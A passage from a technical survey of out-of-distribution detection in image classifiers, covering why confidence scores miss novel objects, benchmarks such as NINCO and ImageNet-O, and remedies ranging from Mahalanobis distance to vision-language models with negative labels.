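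The remaining prediction was that training on extra classes would produce more specific features and so improve detection. In a test with ten known and ten novel CIFAR-100 classes, adding the other 80 classes to the training data raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.89. The score still used only the logits of the ten known classes, so the gain must have come from better features.

Later work supports the hypothesis. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) reports that a network trained on handwritten digits detected noise more easily than characters from other alphabets, which share strokes with digits. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) found that anomaly detectors missed fewer anomalies when the score also counted parts of the input that the learned features could not explain.

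A car half hidden behind a van has fewer visible features, so it could cause a false alarm. In a picture that contains both a car and a sofa, the car activates the familiar features, so the top logit is high and the sofa goes undetected. Nearly every street picture contains something familiar, so a single score for the whole picture looks like a poor way to find a sofa. Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the objects first and scoring each one separately, but this only helps if the object detector draws a box around the sofa.

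The hypothesis also suggests that ensembles will help only modestly unless their members learn different features, which fits the agreement on the letter "I". Dietterich and Guyer also expect deliberate attacks to be easy, since an attacker only has to raise one logit to hide a novel object.

### Classification accuracy and novelty detection

If novelty detection depends on good features for the known classes, more accurate classifiers should also detect novelty better. Vaze and colleagues tested this on small image datasets, holding out some classes from each as novel. Across three methods, the correlation between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC for novelty detection was 0.95.

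They repeated the comparison with networks of several designs trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photo collection. The correlation was 0.88 for novel classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. Within one family of networks, the ResNets, it was at least 0.99 for both.

Better training also improved detection directly, and by far more than switching from softmax to logits did. On TinyImageNet, most papers compared their methods with a softmax baseline with an AUROC of 57.7%, from a network trained for only 30 passes through the data. Vaze and colleagues trained for 100 passes and got 68.9%, which rose to 69.6% when they used the highest logit instead. Longer training and other standard improvements raised this to 83.0%, slightly above the best specialised methods at the time.

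One proposed explanation is calibration. A calibrated classifier is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%, and more accurate networks should tend to be better calibrated. But calibration in this sense only concerns pictures of known classes. A network could be perfectly calibrated on cars and trucks and still label a sofa "car" with 99% confidence, so the explanation based on feature strength seems more convincing.

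The link between accuracy and OOD detection may not hold for networks that are already accurate. Vaze and colleagues noticed that the trend was less clear at very high accuracy. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 models and found that OOD detection improved with accuracy up to a point and then declined slightly. Above that point the correlation was only −0.08, so making a good network more accurate would probably do little for OOD detection.

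A detector with a good average score can also miss many novel inputs. On ImageNet, the highest logit had an AUROC of 78.7% for novel classes dissimilar to the training classes and 72.8% for similar ones. Vaze and colleagues warn against relying exclusively on such methods in practice.

### Where the argument fails

A high-confidence outlier is an OOD input whose confidence score is as high as those of ordinary inputs for a given model and threshold. The carriage with logits 9, 2 and 1 is an example, and it passes the threshold. Its wheels, body and windows might activate enough "car" features to produce the high logit, contrary to the assumption that a novel object activates few of the features learned for known classes.

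The sofa fits that premise, since it activates few features and its logits are low. Softmax confidence fails to flag it only because softmax discards the overall level of the logits. Using the highest logit or energy instead fixes that mistake but does not help detect the carriage.

Dietterich and Guyer's 857 novel pictures included cases like the carriage. In those with the highest top logits, the supporting features contributed more than in an average picture of the known class. By this measure, these novel objects were more typical of the class than many of its real members.

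A network's confidence in an unfamiliar object depends on the features it has learned, which may not match what a person would notice. A deer that a network labels "car" may share no obvious part with a car. This makes it hard to predict from a list of objects which ones will be high-confidence outliers, and benchmarks that grade novel classes by severity level use the tested model's own confidence instead.

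## Outliers that a classifier is confident about

Whether an OOD input is a high-confidence outlier depends on the network, the confidence score and the threshold. The sofa in the earlier example is a high-confidence outlier if the score is softmax confidence, but not if it is the highest logit. The horse-drawn carriage is an outlier of this kind under both scores, though a network with features for horses might give it much lower logits.

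An outlier can pass a confidence threshold without the classifier being very confident. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) studied networks trained on the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes, including a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. For both, the softmax threshold that accepts 95% of images from those classes was only 38%, so an unfamiliar object with 40% confidence would pass.

High-confidence outliers have three known sources: natural objects that share features with a known class, inputs far from all the training data, and images made to fool a network.

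### Natural objects that share features with a known class

Bitterwolf and colleagues built a test set called NINCO from 5,879 pictures in 64 novel classes and checked each picture by eye to make sure it contained no ImageNet object. With thresholds set to accept 95% of ordinary pictures, the softmax rule on a vision transformer missed 52% of the novel pictures, averaged over the classes. The Mahalanobis distance did best on this network but still missed 27.5%.

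Individual classes varied widely around that average. The Mahalanobis distance missed 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which the network often labelled "sea lion", and 91% of the cat-faced spiders. A person might make those mistakes too, but the method also missed 84% of the donuts, which the network confused with bagels, and 73% of the chicken quesadillas, which it confused with burritos.

The fur seal pictures contained enough information to tell the animals apart. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger dataset with a "fur seal" class, labelled 92% of them correctly. The network that missed them had also trained on ImageNet-21k before its final training on the 1,000 classes, so earlier exposure to a kind of object doesn't guarantee that a novelty detector will flag it later.

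The shared features can also be in the background. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) found in *Natural Adversarial Examples* that ImageNet networks associated snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. They observed this in pictures of known classes and suggested that such failures may also explain some confident errors on novel ones. Similarly, the asphalt and lane markings around an unfamiliar object might increase a classifier's confidence that the object is a car.

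### Inputs far from all training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that in a large family of networks, confidence rises as inputs become less like the training data. These networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

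The theorem concerns an input x multiplied by a factor α. For almost any x, the network's top softmax output approaches 1 as α goes to infinity.

The proof has four steps:

1. As long as the same ReLUs are active, each logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. There are finitely many combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, so the input space divides into finitely many regions with flat walls.
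2. These regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never re-enter it. A line running outwards from zero therefore crosses finitely many regions and stays in the last one forever.
3. In that last region, the logit for class k is α⟨v_k, x⟩ + a_k, where v_k and a_k are fixed. It changes at a constant rate as α grows.
4. The logit with the steepest upward slope pulls ahead of the others. The gap grows in proportion to α, and softmax turns a large gap into an output near 1.

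Suppose the logits in the last region are 2α + 1 for car, 1.5α + 3 for truck and −α for pedestrian. At α = 4, the car and truck logits are both 9, and the softmax output is about 0.5 for each of the two. The output for car rises to 0.95 at α = 10 and 0.9997 at α = 20.

The theorem requires that no two classes have the same v_k in a region, because their logits could then stay equal. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine this happening in a normally trained network. Raising the softmax temperature only moves the point of high confidence further out. Entropy also fails. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) point out in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that it approaches zero as the top output approaches 1. The highest logit, by contrast, falls as α grows if every slope in the last region is negative, even while softmax confidence rises.

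The theorem doesn't directly apply to images, which can't move outwards without limit because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, usually scaled to 0 and 1. To see how much this limit helps, Hein and colleagues took random noise images and multiplied their pixel values until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The results were no longer valid images, so they also tested versions forced back into the permitted range.

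| Training data | Median factor needed for 99.9% confidence | Valid images above 95% confidence | The same after training on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.5 | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 28.1 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

So the pixel limit did not prevent high confidence in normally trained networks. The images are odd, though, because multiplying uniform noise by 8.1 and clipping it at 1 sets about 88% of the values to the maximum, which gives a mostly white picture with coloured specks.

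Vernekar and colleagues also found high confidence at finite distances from the training data. They trained a network on two clusters of points in a plane, with an extra penalty for confidence just outside the clusters. All the test points lay in a box 100 units wide, and the network still assigned high confidence to many of those further out.

The last column of the table shows results for a training method that penalises confidence on noise images and on the nearby variations that produce the highest confidence. It lowered the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on noise from 82.5% to 10%, the level at which a ten-class network favours no class. But on CIFAR-100 photographs, which show real objects of other kinds, average confidence was 76.4% with and without this training, and the miss rate barely changed. Reducing confidence far from the training data evidently does little to help detect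 novel objects that resemble known ones.

Not all classifiers are highly confident far from their training data. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on the distance to stored training examples, give nearly equal probabilities to all classes there. The ReLU theorem as stated doesn't cover most vision transformers, which use smoother activation functions.

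The closest everyday equivalent for a car is probably a blank frame from a blocked or broken camera. In tests by Bitterwolf and colleagues, the softmax rule flagged every all-black, all-white and all-grey image on a vision transformer and two versions of ConvNeXt. The Mahalanobis distance flagged none of them on either ConvNeXt. A simple brightness check would also catch such frames, so novel objects that resemble known ones seem to be the harder problem for driving.

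### Images made to fool a network

High-confidence outliers can also be made deliberately. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used a program that repeatedly altered images and kept the changes that raised a network's confidence. It produced images that people could not recognise but that a leading ImageNet network of the time classified with over 99% confidence.

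Images with regular patterns reached a median confidence of 88% across the 1,000 classes, similar to that for natural photographs. Images that began as unstructured noise reached only 22%, even after four times as many rounds. The patterned images often contained fragments typical of the class, such as red stitching on white for "baseball", and repeating a fragment tended to raise confidence slightly. As with the donut, a few features seem to be enough for high confidence without the whole object.

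Some of the images also fooled a second network with a different design. Nguyen and colleagues retrained networks with an extra class for fooling images. Even after many rounds of retraining, the program could still find new images that fooled the networks that read handwritten digits. A low miss rate on objects that turn up by accident is therefore weak evidence of protection against someone who designs an image to pass.

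### Ranking novel classes by a network's own confidence

The donut and fur seal examples show that high-confidence outliers exist, but not how many there are. *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) investigated this by testing 525 publicly available classifiers for the 1,000 ImageNet classes on novel classes from ImageNet-21k, which has about 20,000 classes besides those 1,000.

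They first removed classes that overlap with the known ones. "Bear" had to go because it includes the known class "brown bear", and so did "pool table" because its pictures usually show the known class "pool ball". From every remaining class with at least 200 pictures they took 200 at random, 150 for ranking the class and 50 for testing. A class's severity score is the network's mean confidence on the 150 ranking pictures:

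s = (S(x₁; f) + … + S(x₁₅₀; f)) / 150.

For each network, they sorted the novel classes by mean confidence and picked eleven groups of 1,000 neighbouring classes, spaced evenly along the list, as severity levels. Level 0 contains the classes with the lowest confidence, level 5 those around the median and level 10 those with the highest. The main experiment used softmax confidence and measured AUROC on the 50 test pictures per class, with ImageNet's validation pictures as the ordinary inputs.

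AUROC fell as severity increased for all the networks and was close to chance at level 10. A large vision transformer, ViT-L/32-384, did best at every level. CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions, did well on easier classes. Its best version had a higher average AUROC than 96% of the other models but fell below the median at level 10. Galil and colleagues suspect the drop occurs because similar classes often have similar names.

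One of the hardest classes was the viceroy, an orange and black butterfly that closely resembles the monarch, a known class. All the networks labelled more than half of the viceroy pictures "monarch". An expert can tell the two apart by a black line across the viceroy's hindwing.

Unusually, the viceroy was hard for every network. Most novel classes appeared at each of the eleven difficulty levels for at least one network, so Galil and colleagues conclude that difficulty depends mostly on the network. But with 525 networks, a single odd one is enough to put a class at an extreme, so the finding doesn't show how much two good networks typically differ. It does suggest that a fixed list of "hard objects" would suit some networks much better than others.

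The benefit of switching to another score was just as uneven. ODIN improved most networks but made others worse. It raised the AUROC of ViT-L/32-384 by 0.4% at severity level 0 and by 9% at level 10, but its effect on some other networks worsened as severity rose. The highest logit did worse than softmax on most networks, but it improved ViT-L/32-384 by 10.6% and gave the best result of any combination in the study. Entropy usually helped. Averaging 30 dropout passes helped mainly at the lower levels, and most of that gain came from taking the entropy of the average.

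Galil and colleagues repeated the ranking for each score, so each score was tested on its own hardest classes. However, they used the same ODIN settings for all networks, and tuning these for each network might have made the gains more even.

The networks rank in a similar order at neighbouring levels, but the rank correlation with level 10 is only 0.58 for level 5 and 0.38 for level 0. A network that does well on typical novel objects may therefore not be the best choice for the hardest ones, although the paper reports that the ranking stays similar across levels, so testing a few is usually enough to choose a network. Classification accuracy also predicted detection much less well at levels 9 and 10 than at lower levels. At level 10, the best predictor was how well a network's confidence separated its right predictions from its wrong ones on ordinary pictures.

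### Is the result circular?

An obvious objection to this method is that confidence is bound to do badly at detecting classes that researchers selected because the network was most confident about them.

The objection is right about the downward trend. Sorting classes by confidence almost guarantees that AUROC falls from level 0 to level 10, even for an excellent novelty detector, so the decline alone is not a finding.

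The test's design does not determine how far AUROC falls. If a network gave nearly all ordinary pictures at least 80% confidence and never gave a novel object more than 60%, AUROC would still be close to 1 at level 10. Near-chance detection means that the network was about as confident in the novel pictures as in ordinary ones. This held for a group of 1,000 classes, at least 5% of the novel classes available, so a few unusual cases could not have produced the result.

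Luck with individual pictures can't explain the high confidence either, because the ranking used only the first 150 pictures and confidence stayed high on the 50 test pictures. The method also doesn't determine which changes help. Distillation, in which a network learns to imitate another network's outputs, gave the largest improvement at most levels above 3, while pretraining on ImageNet-21k helped more at levels 0 to 3.

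Prior exposure could have inflated that second result, since the novel classes came from ImageNet-21k and these networks had already trained on them. Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for this effect in their own test set. The advantage of networks trained on ImageNet-21k was not noticeably larger on classes that overlap with that dataset than on other classes, so prior exposure is probably not the main reason for the improvement.

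A more serious problem is that many of the pictures labeled as novel contained known objects. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random pictures from the test set of Galil and colleagues and found an object from the 1,000 known classes in 38.2% of those they could judge. For example, the test set included "orange tree" as a novel class, although "orange" is a known class. A network that confidently identifies the oranges in these pictures is correct, but the test counts this as a failure to detect an outlier.

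Sorting by confidence probably makes the contamination worse, because classes full of known objects should rank near the top. Suppose AUROC at level 10 is 0.55 and the contaminated pictures score just like in-distribution ones. AUROC for the clean pictures is then 0.58 if 38.2% of the pictures are contaminated, and 0.75, a much milder failure, if 80% are. The missed donuts and fur seals in NINCO show that high-confidence outliers remain after careful cleaning, but the near-chance AUROC is less certain.

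Comparing networks is also difficult when each is tested on different classes. Galil and colleagues argue that the comparison is still valid at level 10. If network A does better on its own hardest classes than network B does on B's, then A must also do better than B on B's hardest classes, because those can't be harder for A than A's own hardest classes.

This assumes that the classes with the highest mean confidence also have the lowest AUROC, which need not be true. Say every ordinary picture scores 0.90. A novel class that always scores 0.85 has an AUROC of 1. Another that scores 0.95 half the time and 0.50 the other half has a lower mean, 0.725, but an AUROC of only 0.5. The comparison between two networks is probably sound when the difference is large, but not when it is small.

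### Difficulty set by family trees

The circularity objection does not apply if something other than confidence determines which classes count as hard. In *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) used biological classification instead. They trained networks on 745 bird species or 1,501 insect species and grouped other species by how closely they were related to the known ones. Species in the nearest group shared a genus with a known species, while those in the most distant group, plants and fungi, belonged to other kingdoms. They trained every network from scratch, so none had previously learned the novel species.

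The novel species most closely related to the known ones were the hardest to detect. With the highest logit as the score, AUROC for them was 68.0% for birds and 75.3% for insects, and it was generally higher for more distant relatives. Lang and colleagues call this the "familiarity trap", in which a network tends to mistake a novel species for a very similar known one with high confidence.

These results are well above chance, unlike those at severity level 10. This makes sense, because family relationships only partly match which classes a network confuses. Some of the difficulty also has little to do with novelty, since the bird network was only 67.4% accurate on known species.

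Plants and fungi were harder to detect than animals from other phyla, a less distant group. Lang and colleagues suggest that plants had become familiar because they were often in the background of the training pictures. The highest logit was the best score for all but the most distant group, where disagreement among five networks did better. Neither score solved the problem for close relatives, and a training method designed for them raised AUROC for birds only from 68.0% to 69.9%.

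More recent papers still treat this as a hard problem, including *Learning State-Based Node Representations from a Class Hierarchy for Fine-Grained Open-Set Detection* (2025) and *CLIP-driven Coarse-to-fine Semantic Guidance for Fine-grained Open-set Semi-supervised Learning* (Li, Huang and Guan, 2025).

Mistaking an unfamiliar object for a similar known class is not always dangerous on the road. A new kind of van labeled "car" needs much the same treatment as a car. A horse-drawn carriage labeled "car" might need different treatment, because horses can shy and the carriage is far slower than most cars.

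### Why ImageNet-O misjudges other networks

ImageNet-O is an older test set of high-confidence outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues collected ImageNet pictures from outside the 1,000 standard classes that a ResNet-50 assigned to one of those classes with high softmax confidence. They then chose 2,000 clear ones by hand.

The circularity objection is stronger for ImageNet-O than for the severity levels, which use separate pictures for ranking and testing. ImageNet-O consists of the pictures that passed a ResNet-50's confidence filter, so that network is guaranteed to do poorly on them, and only results for other networks are informative.

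Hendrycks and colleagues report that the pictures fool other networks too. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve. Guessing would score 16.7%, the share of novel pictures in the test. A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, the larger ResNet-152 18.0% and DeiT-base, a vision transformer, 24.8%. Measuring confidence by the highest logit instead of softmax made almost no difference on the networks they tried, although they had selected the pictures with softmax.

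Galil and colleagues tested all 525 of their networks on ImageNet-O. ResNet-50 did worst, and many of the others did quite well. Networks share some weaknesses, so the pictures are harder than average for many of them, but they are hardest for ResNet-50, the design used to select them. Another network's good score may only mean that it makes different mistakes from ResNet-50. It could have just as many high-confidence outliers of its own, most of them absent from the test.

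Bitterwolf and colleagues also found known objects in about 20% of the ImageNet-O pictures they sampled. Such objects can penalise the better network. In one picture from the test sets they examined, a vision transformer confidently recognised oranges behind a flying fox (a kind of bat). "Orange" is a known class, so the answer was correct, but the test counted it as a miss. A ResNet-50 wrongly labelled the same picture "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, and the test counted that as a successful detection.

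## Whether other scores avoid the problem

Other scores may miss the horse-drawn carriage too, even if they improve on softmax confidence. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that no score from a classifier trained only on known classes will reliably detect such inputs. According to the paper, these scores measure how unusual or ambiguous an input is for the network rather than whether it comes from another distribution.

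### The argument

Their argument can be laid out in four steps:

1. A classifier learns only the features that help to separate its own classes.
2. A novel object can therefore produce the same features as a known one.
3. Uncertainty about which known class fits best is not uncertainty about whether any of them fits.
4. Scores computed from the features or outputs therefore make errors that no threshold can remove.

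Li and colleagues trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes: aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It reached 95% accuracy on this task, which didn't require features that distinguish cats from dogs. When they gave it pictures of dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. A score based on distances between features had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) proves a related theorem for training data from a single domain, such as X-rays. The features that mark an image as an X-ray are the same for every class, so a network that keeps only what it needs to predict the label will discard them. The theorem assumes perfect compression, which real networks don't reach, but networks trained on medical images still failed to flag 53% of handwritten digits as out-of-distribution. Street scenes filmed from a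 car might also count as a single domain, though the paper's datasets came from fields like medicine, farming and satellite imaging.

A network can have low confidence in its label for a familiar input and high confidence in its label for a novel one. Some ordinary ImageNet pictures contain objects from several known classes, so low confidence in any one label is appropriate. Output-based scores separated these pictures from novel ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar overlap in networks trained with noisy labels, where low-confidence mistakes on known classes get scores like those of novel inputs.

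A small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs "truck" about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. Larger networks were similarly confident on "striped", a class of striped patterns in the Textures dataset. All the output-based scores that Li and colleagues tried were close to chance at telling these images from known classes, presumably because stripes are a strong feature of some known class, such as the zebra.

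If two pictures produce identical features, any score computed from those features is also identical, so no threshold can tell the pictures apart. The same is true of scores computed from logits, because logits are themselves computed from the features.

### How large the errors are

Li and colleagues tested 14 networks with ImageNet as the normal data and three sets of novel pictures: Textures, the plants and animals of iNaturalist, and ImageNet-OOD, which contains other ImageNet classes. With thresholds set to accept 95% of normal pictures, softmax confidence missed 66.5% of the novel ones on average. The highest logit, energy and entropy each missed over 60%.

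These averages describe common networks and simple scores, and better combinations exist. The highest logit missed about 49% on Textures alone. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) report in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* that the best of 21 scores on a strong recent network, EVA02-L, missed 21.2% on Textures and 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD. But they picked the best score for each test set after seeing the results, and EVA02-L had been trained on ImageNet-21k, the source of ImageNet-OOD.

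Li and colleagues trained an "oracle" to find out how much of the error better scoring could remove. The oracle is a linear classifier that learns from the features of both normal and novel pictures, an advantage no real novelty detector has. It still could not fully separate the two groups on the harder test sets. Li and colleagues call the remainder, one minus the oracle's AUROC, irreducible error.

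An irreducible error of 5% corresponds to an AUROC of 95%, not a miss rate of 5%. If the scores for normal and out-of-distribution pictures followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that accepts 95% of normal pictures would miss about 25% of the out-of-distribution ones.

"Irreducible" is also too strong. The oracle can only draw a flat boundary through one network's final features, so a curved boundary, an earlier layer or another network might do better. But the oracle also gets credit for recognising the particular outlier dataset, which is different from detecting novelty. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) fitted a similar linear rule and found that such recognition made up much of what it learned. On ImageNet networks, its AUROC was 98.9% when it had trained on other pictures from the same outlier set, but 91.7% on an outlier set absent from its training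 data. On CIFAR-100, the drop was from 94.5% to 74.7%.

In a published response, *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) broadly agrees with Li and colleagues, calls their work complementary, and reports the same gap in 19 settings that include documents and text. A rule trained with labelled outliers reached an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no rule fitted only on normal data closed the gap. One apparent failure occurred because the supposedly novel class had been in the training data. The score's AUROC was 0.326, far below chance, but rose to 0.911 after Balachandran removed that class and retrained.

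### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance uses the features and ignores the outputs. This gets around the confusion between two kinds of uncertainty, but it still depends on the features the classifier happened to learn. For a picture x with feature vector φ(x), the squared distance to class c is

d_c² = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c),

where μ_c is the average feature vector of the class and the covariance matrix Σ describes how features vary within classes. The novelty detector takes the distance to the nearest class and flags the picture if it is too large.

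Suppose a network has two features, and pictures of cars average 10 on the first and 4 on the second, with standard deviations of 3 and 0.5. If the features vary independently, the squared Mahalanobis distance is found by dividing each feature's squared difference from the average by its variance and adding the results. An unusually long car at (13, 4) has a squared distance of 3²/9 = 1. A carriage at (10, 5.5) has a squared distance of 1.5²/0.25 = 9, even though it is only 1.5 units from the average and the car is 3 units away. If the features are also normally distributed, a threshold of 6 would accept about 95% of cars and flag the carriage.

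Now suppose the network has 768 features and the carriage is unusual in only one. An ordinary car's squared distance then averages about 768, with a standard deviation of about 39, so the carriage's extra 8 or so is too small to detect reliably. Li and colleagues call this the problem of irrelevant features. When they kept only the directions that worked best for a given outlier set, AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist, so choosing the right directions requires knowing what kind of novelty to expect.

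The distance seems to measure something other than uncertainty about the label. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, a comparison of 56 models, two other feature-based scores were nearly useless for detecting misclassified images, and they separated novel images from correctly classified images about as well as from misclassified ones.

Newer versions first scale every feature vector to the same length. Rozumnyi and colleagues found that a score of this family worked best for six of the eight networks they tested. Their test set contains 655 pictures from ImageNet's validation set that were originally mislabelled and belong to none of the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled "electric ray". These pictures went through the same collection process as the normal ones, so a novelty detector can't exploit a difference in source. The lowest miss rate among the eight networks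 was 64.4%. The test is hard by design, since more than half of the pictures show close relatives of the class in their original label.

### Combining scores or networks

Different scores can miss different outliers, so combining them can catch more. In the two-crescent example of Kaur and colleagues, a rule that checked whether an input's nearest neighbours had matching labels caught 15% of the outliers. Adding the Mahalanobis distance raised this to 54%, then adding a measure of fit to each class raised it to 96%, and adding softmax confidence to 99.6%.

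The gains were less consistent on ImageNet, where Li and colleagues added a normalised Mahalanobis score to softmax confidence. The combination helped some networks on Textures, but had no clear advantage over either score alone on iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD. Combining scores can catch inputs that one score misses, but if the network produces the same features for a dog and a cat, both scores fail.

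Weights fitted on some outlier sets can also work less well on others. Lee and Kang fitted a combination of 13 distance-based quantities on CIFAR-100 networks. Its AUROC was 85.2% on the outlier sets used for fitting but 80.4% on unseen sets, slightly below the 80.8% of a fixed formula with nothing to tune. Tuning a single constant on a separate validation set did not inflate the AUROC in this way, so the problem seems to start with more flexible rules.

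Ensembles try to separate the two kinds of uncertainty directly. For several networks given the same picture,

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy + disagreement.

If one network gives an image 0.99 for "car" and 0.01 for "truck" and another gives the reverse, their average is 0.5 for each class, with an entropy of 0.69 nats. Each network alone has an entropy of only 0.06, so disagreement accounts for the other 0.64 or so. If both networks give a second image 0.5 for each class, the entropy of the average is also 0.69, but disagreement is zero. A novelty detector based on disagreement would flag the first image and accept the second as ambiguous.

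Li and colleagues object that disagreement shrinks as the training set grows, even though novel objects don't become any rarer. They demonstrated this by estimating the uncertainty of a final layer that uses features from a fixed network to classify images as aeroplanes, dogs or trucks. With more training data, novelty detection got worse and approached that of a single network.

That experiment is an unfavorable test of ensembles because every version of the final layer used the same features, whereas separately trained networks can learn different ones. But separately trained networks may still agree about an unfamiliar object such as a sofa, and training them on more pictures of cars won't guarantee that they disagree.

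### Training on outliers

Outlier exposure gives a network a reason to learn features that its own classes don't require. During training, the network also receives pictures of other things, and a second term in the loss rewards it for spreading its confidence evenly over the classes:

loss = average ℓ(f(x), y) over known pictures + α × average ℓ(f(x′), u) over outliers.

Here ℓ is the usual classification loss, y is the correct label, u assigns equal probability to every class, and α is the weight given to the outliers.

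When Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with outlier photographs, detection improved on most sets of novel classes, though not on handwritten digits, which look very different from those photographs. However, accuracy on altered pictures of known classes fell by more than 10%. The alterations included simulated fog and snow, so a car using this method might detect novel objects better but make more mistakes in bad weather.

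The choice of outliers matters a great deal. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that methods trained on labelled outliers tend to do better than others but need complete and relevant data. *AP-OOD* (2026) explains that outlier exposure uses a large, varied collection as a stand-in because representative outliers are hard to find. Variety seems to help. In Lee and Kang's tests, the gap between familiar and unseen outlier sets narrowed with each set they added for fitting and was still narrowing when they ran out of sets.

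Another option is to add an "unknown" class, so that a high softmax output can mean that the input fits none of the original classes. Vernekar and colleagues tested this on their two clusters of points, where penalising confidence just outside the clusters had left high confidence further out. When they used the same surrounding outliers to train an extra class instead, the network labelled the distant points correctly. Far from the data, one class nearly always dominates a ReLU network's softmax output, and here it was the "unknown" class. Both methods worked when the training outliers covered the whole area.

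Surrounding the data with outliers is much harder for images. Even in two dimensions, a generative network that Vernekar and colleagues trained to produce outliers left parts of the boundary uncovered. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the "unknown" class. It classified bottles and cans as unknown because they resemble cups, but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. They consider an extra class the most natural fix if its examples represent what the network will later encounter, but say this is unrealistic in autonomous driving.

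### Generative models

A generative model learns the distribution of the training pictures, p(x), without class labels. It can be used as a novelty detector by counting pictures with low probability density as novel. The first premise does not apply to this detector, because the model has no classes to separate.

Density scores can fail because low density under the training distribution doesn't imply high density under some other one. In a one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues, normal inputs follow a bell curve around 0 and novel ones a bell curve around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The points 2 and −2 have the same density under the curve for normal inputs, so a density score treats them alike. But if both kinds of input are equally common, an input at 2 is about seven times as likely to be novel as normal, while one at −2 is about 400 times as likely to be normal as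 novel.

A model that fits the training data better can be worse at detecting novel inputs. Li and colleagues took the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis distance and gradually replaced its covariance matrix with a trivial one. Detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved as the model's fit to ImageNet features got worse. They also tested a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, and used how well it restored noisy pictures as the score. It did fairly well on iNaturalist but failed on Textures, where it often restored patterns of a kind it had never trained on.

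Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, agree that density alone fails but defend the likelihood ratio as a principled method. The ratio compares a picture's density under two models, and in the bell-curve example it separates 2 from −2 correctly. However, it needs a model of the novel inputs, so someone again has to decide what those inputs look like.

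### Large pretrained models

A network trained on a huge range of pictures should have features for far more than 19 or 1,000 classes. DINOv2, for instance, learns from internet-scale image collections without class labels. Such training most directly challenges the premise that features serve only the known classes, and Li and colleagues accept that it generally improves detection. Even so, the largest DINOv2 model, ViT-G/14, had an irreducible error of over 5% on ImageNet-OOD. With the highest logit as the score, it missed 45% of the ImageNet-OOD pictures and 34% of the textures.

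A detector can also use pretrained features alone, measuring the distance from a new picture to its nearest neighbours in the training data. Yang and colleagues tested this method on single-domain datasets, where it missed 0.9% of pictures from other domains but 79.7% of novel classes within the domain. They suggest using pretrained features to reject pictures from other domains and the classifier's own features for the rest. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) uses a pretrained network as a teacher while training the classifier, which cut the average miss rate for other domains from 25.6% to 13.9% with a Mahalanobis score. The teacher alone missed 81% of novel classes within the domain, a problem the paper calls largely unsolved. A sofa in the lane would be such a novel class if street scenes count as one domain.

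Vision-language models such as CLIP offer another route. They turn pictures and text into vectors that are similar when the two match, so a user can define classes by name. A novelty detector can then compare a picture with the names of known classes and with "negative" labels, names of things outside the list:

score = A_known / (A_known + A_negative).

Each A is a sum of exp(similarity / 0.01) over the names in its group. Suppose a picture of a carriage has a similarity of 0.28 to "car", the only known class, and 0.20 to "sofa", the only negative label. The score is 0.9997, which is confidently wrong. Adding the negative label "horse-drawn carriage", which has a similarity of 0.32 to the picture, lowers the score to 0.02.

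Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight such models on their mislabelled ImageNet pictures. These are the miss rates with 95% of normal pictures accepted:

| Negative labels | Average of eight models | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| None (best output-based score) | 77.8% | 71.8% |
| General dictionary | 74.6% | 68.9% |
| Similar things listed by a language model | 58.6% | 51.3% |
| True names of the novel objects | 13.8% | 6.0% |

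With the language model's list of about 19,600 names, the best model still accepted half of the novel pictures. With the true names, it missed very few. The features evidently contained enough information to tell these objects apart, so the model failed here mostly because the list lacked the right names, and features shared by novel and known objects explain little of the failure.

Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* that methods based on vision-language models usually beat image-only ones and tolerate image noise well, but that rephrasing the text can change their performance considerably. Texture pictures were again a weak point, since their vectors lay close to those of ordinary ImageNet pictures.

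### Partial remedies and a narrower task

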